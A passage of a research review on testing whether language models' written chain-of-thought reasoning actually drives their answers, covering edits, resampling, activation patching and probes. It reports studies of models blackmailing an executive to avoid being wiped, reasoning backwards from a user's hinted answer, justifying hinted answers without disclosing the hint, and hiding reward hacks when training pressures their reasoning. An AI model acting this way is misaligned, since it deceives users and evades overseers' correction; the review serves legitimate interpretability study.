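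The earlier example of Claude working backwards from a hint on a math problem also fits the idea that a goal shapes the steps before it. But the user supplied that goal, so the example doesn't show Claude setting a subgoal of its own.

Nainani and colleagues describe two studies of networks that play games, which provide a closer comparison. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that the chess network Leela represents good moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns. Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and found states that encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve it. Many of those moves are useful only because they make later ones possible, like subgoals in a proof or a program. But each network learned a single game with fixed rules, so researchers can list the possible moves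 and label the right ones for each position. This is much harder for a model writing a proof, because a proof can have many valid routes and no agreed set of steps.

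## What happens to the answer when a written step is changed or removed?

A model might write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" and then answer "Austin". To test whether the answer depends on that sentence, researchers can delete it, change "Texas" to "California", or cut the text off before it and let the model continue. Unlike activation patching, which changes what happens inside a forward pass, these edits change only the text the model reads, so they also work on models whose activations researchers can't inspect. They can show that an answer depends on a written step, but not how the model uses it.

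### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced tests that much of the later work builds on. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences. The team then edited the chains in four ways.

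Cutting a chain of thought short tests whether the model's answer was already fixed before the chain ended. If it was, half the chain should lead to the same answer as the whole chain. Inserting a mistake is another way to test this, because a wrong step shouldn't change an answer that doesn't depend on the written steps. Replacing the chain with rows of dots tests whether it helps only by giving the model more tokens to compute over. Rewording the chain tests whether it helps through information hidden in its exact wording.

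In one multiple-choice algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written working, it continued from the wrong figure and arrived at 6%. Since 6% wasn't one of the options, it chose 4.67%.

For the cuts and the mistakes, the team plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the chain came before the edit, then measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means the edits never changed an answer.

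| Question set | Accuracy without and with a chain of thought | Area for cuts | Area for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28%, 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42%, 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68%, 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96%, 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers depended little on its written reasoning for easy science questions, but heavily for algebra (AQuA). The LogiQA result is more surprising. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other set except AQuA. Accuracy can stay about the same despite this dependence if the reasoning corrects some answers and spoils about as many others.

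The dots didn't improve accuracy, and rewording the steps made little difference. This counts against the idea that written steps helped this model because of the extra tokens or the exact phrasing. But the developers hadn't trained it to use dots, and its chains of thought were far shorter than those of today's reasoning models.

Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets, writing a chain of thought changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. A larger model can answer more questions without writing out steps, so it depends less on them.

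Each edit can rule out only one way the written reasoning might be misleading. A chain that passes all four tests affects the answer through its meaning, but could still leave out part of the model's computation.

An inserted mistake may be so unnatural that it distorts everything the model writes next. For this reason, *LIFT* (2025) recommends truncation as a check, and measures how much the log-probability of the answer falls when a step and everything after it are removed. But truncation can't show which of the removed steps mattered.

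### Measuring one sentence at a time

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the sentences that matter most in a long chain of thought. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. They chose 10 competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

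The simplest measure is *forced-answer importance*. The researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, 100 times each. They compared the answers it gave just before a sentence with those it gave just after. Calculations scored highest on this measure. Other studies use forced answers to find out when a model settles on its answer.

Forcing the model to answer immediately underestimates the effect of sentences that help only later. "Let's convert the number to decimal" may lead the model to the right answer, but not if it has to answer before doing the conversion. The researchers therefore also let the model finish its solution. They generated 100 continuations that kept a sentence $S$, and 100 that started just before $S$, where the model wrote a new sentence $T$ instead.

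Often $T$ says much the same as $S$, and then the comparison reveals little. The team kept only the replacements that differed in meaning, as judged by a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. The result is the sentence's *counterfactual importance*:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of final answers when $S$ stays, and $p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)$ is the distribution when a sentence with a different meaning replaces it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

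$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

In an invented example, the model answers "19" in 80% of continuations and "20" in the rest when the sentence stays. When another sentence replaces it, the model answers "19" in 40% and "20" in 60%. The divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. If the sentence made no difference, the divergence would be 0. The measure shows that a sentence changes the distribution of answers, but not whether it helps or harms.

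Calculations scored low on counterfactual importance, and sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or backtrack scored highest. One of the team's examples, a problem asking how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has, shows why. The model first arrived at 20 because each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, only three digits, so the correct answer is 19.

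The model's chance of reaching the right answer, 19, fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model proposed to convert the number to decimal and count the binary digits. Of five alternatives the researchers list for this sentence, the two that began converting the number led to the right answer, while the other three, such as "Let me think about the conversion process", led to the wrong one. Once the model had chosen the decimal route, the multiplications that followed were nearly inevitable, and if you remove one, the model usually writes it again. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 doesn't reveal the sentence's effect, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

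The sample is small, and the team chose problems on which the model's success was uncertain, since otherwise the answers would hardly vary. The same kinds of sentence ranked highest when they repeated the analysis with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but they used the same 10 problems. The estimates become unreliable when fewer than about 10 of the replacements differ in meaning. This particularly affects calculations, because the model tends to replace them with similar ones.

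### How well the measures agree

Bogdan and colleagues also tried attention suppression, which leaves the text unchanged. They stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions changed for each later sentence. In the hexadecimal problem, this linked two sentences that were 31 sentences apart. In the first, the model decided to check its answer of 20, and in the second it arrived at 19 instead.

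They compared these links with those they found by resampling. The average rank correlation was 0.20, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34. The team also looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and ranked sentences by how much attention these heads give them. That ranking correlated at 0.22 with a sentence's effect on later sentences under resampling, and at 0.19 with its effect under suppression.

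The correlations were positive in nearly all the solutions, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The team calls the agreement between suppression and resampling substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Suppression captures only a sentence's direct influence, while resampling also includes its effects through the sentences in between. But a correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. A sentence that one method ranks as important may be unremarkable by the other, so anyone making a claim about "the important steps" needs to name the method. Suppression also gives the model an unnatural input, in which a sentence is present but nothing after it can attend to it.

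Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, returned to simple deletion with a method called AttriCoT. It works on one finished chain of thought and generates no new text. The researchers delete one step, keep everything else, and compute how probable the model finds each later step:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t} \log P(\text{token } j \text{ of step } t \mid \text{all remaining earlier text})$$

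This method deletes each written step in turn, then fits a linear model that gives every earlier step a weight for its effect on every later one. A chain with 144 steps needs roughly 144 forward passes, plus a few for the sentences of the question, whereas resampling needs 100 complete continuations from every step.

AttriCoT measures how much a step supports the later steps that the model actually wrote. Resampling shows what the model would have written without that step. In the hexadecimal problem, deleting a multiplication could make the sum that follows from it much less probable. The multiplication would still score low under resampling if the model wrote it again.

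Wei and colleagues compared methods by deleting the steps that each method ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of later steps fell. AttriCoT beat attention suppression in almost every combination of four models and five datasets, by 3% to 19% on school mathematics. The test favours AttriCoT because its weights come from the same kind of deletion and the same probabilities. Asking a language model to read the chain and rank the steps did considerably worse than either method. Nikankin and colleagues had similarly found that Gemini could barely identify important sentences from the text.

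Deleting one step at a time can miss steps that matter. If two steps state the same result, removing either one changes the answer little, so both look unimportant.

### Steps that are redundant but informative

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to deal with this by testing each step under two conditions. Their True-Thinking Score, or TTS, uses the probability $p$ that the model gives to its original final answer when it has to answer right after the step. They compare the step $s$ with an altered version $s'$, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well:

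$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|p_{\text{intact}}(s) - p_{\text{intact}}(s')\big| + \big|p_{\text{altered}}(s) - p_{\text{altered}}(s')\big|\Big)$$

When the earlier steps are intact, the difference that changing a step makes to the answer measures necessity, which is whether the answer gets worse when that step is wrong. When the earlier steps are altered, the difference measures sufficiency, which is whether the step can lead the model to the answer without their support.

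In an example with invented probabilities, one step repeats a result from a few lines earlier. With the earlier steps intact, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.98 if the repeated result is right and 0.97 if it is altered, so the step is almost entirely unnecessary. With the earlier steps altered, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.10, so a correct step is nearly enough to recover the answer by itself. The score is the average of the two differences, (0.01 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.305, whereas a test of necessity alone would give the step only 0.01.

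The team raised or lowered the numbers in a step by up to 3, or deleted the step if it contained no numbers. The 2026 version of the paper covers eleven models with up to about a trillion parameters. The team calls steps with very low scores "decorative". On competition mathematics, the share of steps scoring 0.005 or less was nearly 60% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were calculations, but in some the model was checking its own work. One model calculated the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches and then checked it by recalculating to more decimal places, and every sentence of the check scored below 0.005.

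Zhao and colleagues tested whether models can do without such steps by removing them and having Nemotron3-Super-120B answer from what remained. The model kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half, but its accuracy fell quickly when the highest-scoring steps were removed. They also trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 solutions shortened this way. Its average solution to held-out problems fell from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. This is a reduction of a third, not the 66% that the paper reports, since 488 is 67% of 732.

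### Is a step below 0.005 decorative?

A score of 0.005 means that altering the step changed the probability of the answer by half a percentage point on average. That effect is tiny, but the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The researchers tested it indirectly by building steering directions from the difference between a model's activations on steps with a score of zero and on steps with higher scores. Steering had almost no effect when the higher scores were still below 0.03. This suggests that the model processes those steps much like steps with a score of zero. If so, the 0.005 cut-off is too low, and even more steps would count as decorative.

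But a weak steering effect may mean that the two groups of steps were too similar to yield a clear direction. The effect also grew roughly in line with the score, which looks more like a gradual scale than a sharp boundary between steps that contribute to the answer and steps that don't.

A bigger problem, shared with forced-answer importance, is that the model has to answer immediately after the step. In the hexadecimal problem, the decision to convert to decimal would probably score low, because the model couldn't give the right answer on the spot with or without that sentence. Yet resampling showed it to be the most important sentence in the solution. Later steps do tend to score higher, as you would expect if early ones come too soon to affect a forced answer.

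The pruning result doesn't settle this, because a plan may no longer be needed once the calculations it led to are on the page. The low scores are good evidence that much of a finished solution is unnecessary for reading off the answer, but weaker evidence that the model would have found the answer without writing those steps.

### Written steps matter more on harder problems

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026), Jia and Mu studied how a model continues from a mistake. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model carry on. They distinguished three outcomes: following the mistake to a wrong answer (*error propagation*), pointing out the mistake and recovering (*self-correction*), and reaching the right answer without mentioning the mistake (*silent bypass*).

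The table shows how often the mistake led to a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets.

| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions | Hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, mistakes did more damage on the tasks that the model found harder. But the type of mistake also differed between tasks. The mistakes in school mathematics were changed numbers or operations, while those in the other tasks were misleading sentences, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations of task and mistake type on Gemma. Misleading sentences led to a wrong answer in only 6.5% of school mathematics cases. Changed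 numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on a difficult arithmetic task, compared with 3.9% in school mathematics.

Their statistical model attributes 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of mistake, but this understates how much the type can matter. On the difficult arithmetic task, misleading sentences led to a wrong answer only 18.6% of the time, 46 percentage points less than changed numbers. On two other tasks from the puzzle set, changed numbers had slightly less effect than misleading sentences. The clearest evidence that difficulty matters comes from comparing subjects within the exam questions, which all have the same format and received the same kinds of mistake. Those mistakes led to a wrong answer between 7.5% of the time, in high-school psychology, and 53.7% of the time, in global facts.

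The figures for the puzzles are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found that mistakes had caused a wrong answer in 24% of the puzzle cases, compared with 44% in the study's own labels. The tasks still ranked in the same order, with exam questions at 15% and school mathematics at 0%.

The reasoning model in the last row fits the pattern less well. Edits affected it least on exam questions, where it was most accurate, but they also hardly affected it in school mathematics, where it was much less accurate. For this model, the researchers edited the solution it presents after its long private reasoning, so the result may not apply to edits of that reasoning. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

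A mistake does more damage on a hard problem, perhaps because the model needs the written step more, or perhaps because it is worse at noticing and repairing the mistake. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the earlier truncation test helps because it introduces no mistake that needs repair. In that test, the answers also depended most on the text in the two sets where the model was least accurate. This makes it more likely that greater need is at least part of the explanation.

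### When the model quietly repairs a mistake

In school mathematics, Gemma silently bypassed 94.5% of the mistakes. Jia and Mu interpret this as the model finding the answer by an internal shortcut, without using the written chain. But suppose a question mentions 3 boxes, the edited step changes this to 7, and the model continues with 3. The model may have taken the right number from the question and then relied on its next written steps as usual. The edit shows that the model didn't depend on that sentence being right, but not that the sentence played no part in the original solution.

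It is also hard to tell silent bypass from self-correction. The researchers had another language model classify the outcomes, and the share of recovered answers it labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on its instructions. The two human checkers agreed on nearly every case, but they often judged an answer to be a silent bypass when the study had labelled it self-correction. Only the proportion of wrong answers is stable enough to rely on.

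### Text the model would not have written

A model may also react unusually to an inserted sentence because it would never have written that sentence itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared inserted text with the model's own. In their main scenario, an AI model that manages a company's email learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmail the executive. The team tried to prevent this by adding a sentence of doubt or ethical concern to the chain of thought.

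The researchers wrote some of the sentences by hand and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. These sentences had little effect on the rate of blackmail. The researchers also had the model continue from the chosen point many times and picked a continuation that began with a suitable sentence. Sentences chosen this way had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether.

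This is a serious problem for experiments that insert text, because a small effect may only mean that the model disregarded a sentence that didn't fit. But part of the difference may come from how relevant the sentence is, not how natural it is. The handwritten sentences were generic, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", whereas a sentence that the model writes in context can respond to the specific idea before it. For example, "However, that's speculative" came straight after a far-fetched plan.

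The immediate effects were the opposite in mathematics, where the model carried on as if nothing had happened after 32.3% of its own sentences and 9.2% of the handwritten ones. In the blackmail scenario, it did so after 11.4% of its own sentences and 24.5% of the handwritten ones. So models don't simply ignore text that isn't theirs, and they might even pay more attention to an inserted mistake in a mathematics problem than to a natural one. The safest approach is to run both kinds of test and see whether the results agree.

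### When a deleted idea comes back

Resampling has a difficulty of its own. A model can leave out an idea at one point and write it a few sentences later, so that deleting it once appears to change nothing. Macar and colleagues dealt with this by resampling again each time the idea returned. They counted how many rounds it took before the idea stayed away, and called this number its *resilience*. They then measured importance using only continuations in which no later sentence resembled the deleted one:

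$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $T_j$ is the new sentence at position $j$, so the condition covers the rest of the chain and not just the first replacement.

The team applied this to four reasoning models that had chosen blackmail. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect. All types of sentence had seemed about equally important under the ordinary measure, which allows the idea to return.

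The self-preservation result suggests that these statements did little to cause the blackmail. It covers only what the models wrote, and the researchers acknowledge that a motive in the activations could still influence behaviour. The result for plans is harder to interpret. A chain of thought that never mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, so selecting such chains will almost automatically produce a large difference in outcomes. The selection can also favour chains that differ in other ways, such as those in which the model stopped discussing the executive early on.

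### Steps that affect the answer without explaining it

Macar and colleagues also moved written reasoning from one prompt to another. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model exam questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the suggested answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint.

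They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of the chain, and had the model finish the solution 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The more of the chain they pasted in, the more often the model chose the suggested answer, although it could no longer see the hint. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

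If the model had copied the hint and written the rest for show, the text alone would have influenced the answer much less. The written steps did influence the answer, but a person reading them would not have learned about the professor. The experiment covers only questions where the hint changed the answer, with one hand-picked chain for each. Earlier research that the team cites found that hints of this kind don't change the answer in more than 80% of cases.

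## Does the answer depend on the internal state behind a written step?

If changing "Texas" to "California" in a model's written reasoning changes the answer to "Sacramento", the model may just be following the new text. The change doesn't show that the activations at the word "Texas" produced "Austin" in the original run. If the answer stays the same, the model may have got "Texas" from the activations at "Dallas" instead. To test the internal state, researchers can leave the words as they are and patch the activations at the tokens of the written step.

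### Patching a written step

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested this with lists of made-up facts. Each question gives a starting word and two to six relations to follow, and the model must write down the result of each lookup before it answers. The words are invented, so the model can't recall the answer from its training.

Imagine a prompt in which the friend of Blim is Grunkum and the town of Grunkum is Vosk. Asked for the town of Blim's friend, the model writes "Grunkum" as its first step and "Vosk" as its answer. The test of the first step goes as follows:

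1. The researchers change one fact, so that the friend of Blim is now Tarlo. The prompt already gives Tarlo's town as Pell, so the answer should now be "Pell".
2. They run the model on this changed prompt and save the activations at the tokens where it writes "Tarlo".
3. They return to the original prompt and the original text, and insert the saved activations at the word "Grunkum", at one layer.
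4. They let the model continue, and count a success only if it answers "Pell".

They used only runs in which the model originally gave the right answer in the right format, which left 224 of 250 questions for Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often each change led this model to the predicted answer.

| What the researchers changed | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Activations at the written step (layer 8 of 36) | 76.9% |
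| Activations at a random position outside the steps | 11.3% |
| Activations at the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| The word itself in the written step | 88.2% |

The 83% is a rough upper limit for patching, since changing the fact in the prompt should affect everything the model writes afterwards. Patching the written step came close to that limit. The text still contained "Grunkum", but the model usually continued as if it had written "Tarlo", so its later computation must use the activations at that step. In longer chains, the patch probably works by changing the next step the model writes, and later steps can then follow from the text.

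How to interpret the result depends on which layer is patched. In the lowest layers, an activation contains little more than the identity of its word, so patching there is nearly the same as swapping the word. For this reason, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane chose layer 8 for their main result, although layer 4 gave a slightly higher figure (78.3%). By layer 20, patching had no effect, presumably because the information used by later tokens had already reached them in lower layers.

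### Do text edits overstate the effect?

On matched cases, editing the text produced the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than patching did. Only the text edit worked in 111 cases, and only the patch worked in 14. The gap was 20.2 points on questions that needed two lookups and 6.6 points on those that needed six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits exaggerate how much the answer depends on the written steps, especially on easy questions.

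But the 83% ceiling is below the 88.2% for text edits, so some of the gap must come from the limits of patching. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in the text and in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it, while a text edit removes it everywhere. Patches also lose information when the two words have different numbers of tokens. The gap therefore doesn't measure how often the model bypasses its written steps.

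The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps. Its success rate fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the smaller model's written steps become mere narration on longer problems. The model may also be failing to complete the new chain. After a patch early in a six-step chain, it must still get several unfamiliar lookups right to reach the predicted answer, and it had solved only 120 of the 250 original questions in a usable form. Its score for text edits was also lower on the longest chains.

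The study covers two small models from one family, on a task with few ways to find the answer except by following the steps. Arithmetic offers more ways, and there the comparison between patches and edits gave the opposite result. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in stages. For 111 + 435, for example, it writes "511 + 30 = 541" on the way to 546. They changed a digit in one of the written numbers, such as 511 to 611, and checked whether the model's next number changed to match. It did only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the total into its answer, it used the altered total about half the time and the original one otherwise.

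For one of the addition steps, Kang and colleagues then patched the activations at each layer instead. Patching layers 5 to 19 usually gave the altered result, while patching lower or higher layers mostly left the original. They suggest that the lower layers detect that something is wrong and that the model then relies on other sources for the number. A patch in the middle layers would come too late for that check to detect it. In support of this, the model followed edited numbers more often when they forced it to use attention patterns from undisturbed runs.

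If they are right, an edit can change the dependence it is supposed to measure, so a step the model normally uses may look unused. A model can easily spot a wrong sum and redo it from the question, but it can spot a wrong lookup only by going back to the list of facts. That may be why edits scored lower than patches in one study and higher in the other. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane advise treating scores from text edits as upper bounds, but the addition results show this isn't always safe.

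### Where along the chain the steps stop mattering

A step may matter near the start of a chain and not near the end. To look for such a change, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, returned to editing text, but measured the effect on logits, which can move even if the answer stays the same. They put a mistake into one step, such as "15 × 2 = 32", deleted everything after it, and looked at the model's preference for the correct answer. Let $m$ be the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token. Their measure, normalised logit difference decay (NLDD), is

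$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the mistake reduces $m$ from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. If $m$ rises to 6 instead, the NLDD is −50, which means that the model prefers the correct answer more strongly after the mistake. (The paper also divides each $m$ by a constant for the model, but this cancels out.)

Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems from each of three tasks. On school mathematics, the average NLDD was about 96 for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.1, and 61.5 for Gemma 2. On logic puzzles about invented categories, it was 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder, 20.6 for Llama and −52.5 for Gemma, although Gemma answered 99% of these puzzles correctly. The researchers take the negative score to mean that Gemma already has the answer and that its written reasoning interferes. A simpler explanation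 may be that the puzzles have true-or-false answers, and some corrupted steps, such as "No wumpus is a zumpus", push a model towards "False" regardless of the rest of the chain.

The step with the highest average NLDD is what they call the *reasoning horizon*. They place it 70–85% of the way through the chain and say that later steps contribute little or even do harm. Their own results are more varied:

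| Task | Steps in chain | Llama | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 8 | step 6 | step 5 | step 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | step 11 | step 11 | step 9 |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | step 16 | step 16 | step 11 |

These positions range from 63% to 100% of the chain. For two models, the peak on logic puzzles is the last step, so there are no later steps that could be unimportant. The school mathematics results fit the idea of a horizon better, because scores are near zero towards the end. But the researchers point out that a low score can mean either that the model relies little on a step or that the earlier steps were already enough to give the answer. A final line that repeats the total would score low in both cases. The horizon is therefore better evidence of when the text contains enough to answer than of when the model stops using what it writes.

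### Moving a state out of the chain

If the activation behind a written step carries the information needed for the answer, it might help the model even without the step's text. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this on 1,319 school mathematics problems in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They took the activation at one token of a model's written reasoning and copied it into the same layer at the last token of a prompt that asked for only the final number, then let the model continue.

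Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written reasoning and 8.7% without. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including most of those the model had got wrong with written reasoning. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure was 99.7%. These results are less impressive than they look, because the team tried every token of the chain at about half of the layers, which for Llama comes to nearly 3,000 attempts per problem. A typical patch worked about 20% to 31% of the time, depending on the depth.

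Part of the effect comes from the disturbance itself. When the team replaced the activation in successful patches with a random vector of the same length, 20.7% still gave the right answer. The other four-fifths depended on something in the activation, though not necessarily a solution or an intermediate result.

In one example, the patched model ignored the instruction to give only a number and solved the problem again in writing, which suggests another explanation. The problem says that George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and asks how many fruits he has. In its original written reasoning, Llama took 145% of 200 to be 29 and answered 229. After the team patched in the activation from the word "find" in that faulty reasoning, the model calculated that 45% of 200 is 90, added this to 200 to get 290 pears, and answered 490.

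This was common among the successes. Patches worked 62.5% of the time when they made Llama write a full solution, but only 10.8% of the time when they made it give just a number, which is hardly more than with no patch. Activations from verbs worked 41.8% of the time, and those from the results of calculations only 19.2%. Activations from early tokens also worked more often than those from late ones. We would expect the reverse if the activations mainly carried intermediate results. Many of the patches seem to have started the model on a useful approach, which it then worked through in text with the question still in its context.

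Mehrafarin and Konstas later found evidence that the patches also carry something specific to the question. For each question, they averaged the activations whose patches had worked, subtracted half the average of those whose patches had failed, and turned the activation at the end of the direct-answer prompt to point in the resulting direction. Across 25 tasks, this raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for written reasoning. On school mathematics, the model still wrote out some working, but used about 39 tokens instead of 179. A single direction averaged over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%, so a general switch into a reasoning mode can't explain the improvement.

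However, building each direction requires knowing the right answer, because the researchers use it to decide which patches worked. On a true-or-false question, they could end up with a direction that just means "True". Turning the activation towards the average of the failed patches lowered accuracy to 9%, as one would expect if some directions carry particular answers, right or wrong. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a program to predict the direction from the prompt alone, accuracy did not improve. The experiment shows that a suitable internal state can replace most of the written text, but not that the model can reach that state without writing that text.

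Model size may also matter. Chen, Plaat and van Stein moved a small set of features from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. This made the right answer more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million.

### Steps worked out backwards from a hint

All these experiments trace how a written step influences what comes after it. An expected answer can also determine the step written before it. Lindsey and colleagues found this in the cosine problem described earlier, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand.

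In the attribution graph for the written value, 0.8, features for the "4" in the hint combined with features for dividing by 5. The division features drew on the "5" in the question and in the model's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5". Together, the two sets of features activated features for 4 / 5 = 0.8, which promoted the digit 8. The graph contained no sign that the model had computed a cosine.

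The team tested this in Claude itself by suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5, and each suppression moved the model away from 0.8. They also changed the number in the hint, and the model consistently produced working that led to the new number. When they changed the hint in a problem that needed the square root of 64, the model always computed 8 and reached the correct answer, although it sometimes expressed doubt first. Changing the hint is a useful check because it needs no access to the model's activations.

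Researchers could easily miss this if they only edited the written step. If someone changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well multiply by 5 and answer 3, so the step would appear to be a working part of the calculation. The answer would depend on the step, but the step came from the hint. To discover the hint's role, researchers have to trace where the step came from as well as what it affects.

As in the Dallas case, the graph can't explain the attention patterns, so it doesn't show why the model attended to the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied hints more systematically, in multiple-choice questions across several families of models. Their probes could detect reasoning that justifies a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, in some cases before the model had written any of it. The probes don't show whether these models work backwards as Claude did.

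### Training can change the link

Training can change the connection between a model's text and its computation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to earn reward) became 61% less frequent during the run, while the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the written reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

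## When in the written reasoning does the model settle on its answer?

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers. If its activations already contain the final answer after the first few lines, the rest of the text may not have helped to produce it. To test this, researchers try to predict the final answer from the activations at each point in the chain of thought, and compare the prediction with what the model has worked out in writing so far. If the answer can be predicted before the text reaches it, the model may have settled on that answer, or it may have only a first guess that later reasoning could change.

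### Three ways to follow the answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of the MMLU exam questions, mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

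Researchers predicted at each step of a response which option the model would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct, using a probe, a forced answer, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far. Gemini could name an option or reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet favour one.

An ordinary linear probe, which reads the activation at a single token, did little better than chance. It was right on 31.85% of R1's MMLU responses, where chance is about 28%. Most tokens in a long solution have little to do with the final choice, so the activation at any one token may not reveal the answer.

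The team therefore used an attention probe, which combines the activations of all the tokens up to a given point $T$. In its simplest form, it scores each token, turns the scores into weights, and classifies the weighted average:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_{s \le T} e^{q \cdot h_s}}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W \sum_{t \le T} a_t h_t + b\Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $q$, and $q$ determines which tokens count most. Boppana and colleagues cut the responses off at random points during training so that the probe would work anywhere in the text. The probe was right 87.98% of the time, averaged over all positions. With random labels it scored 28.24%, no better than chance.

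### Easy questions and hard ones

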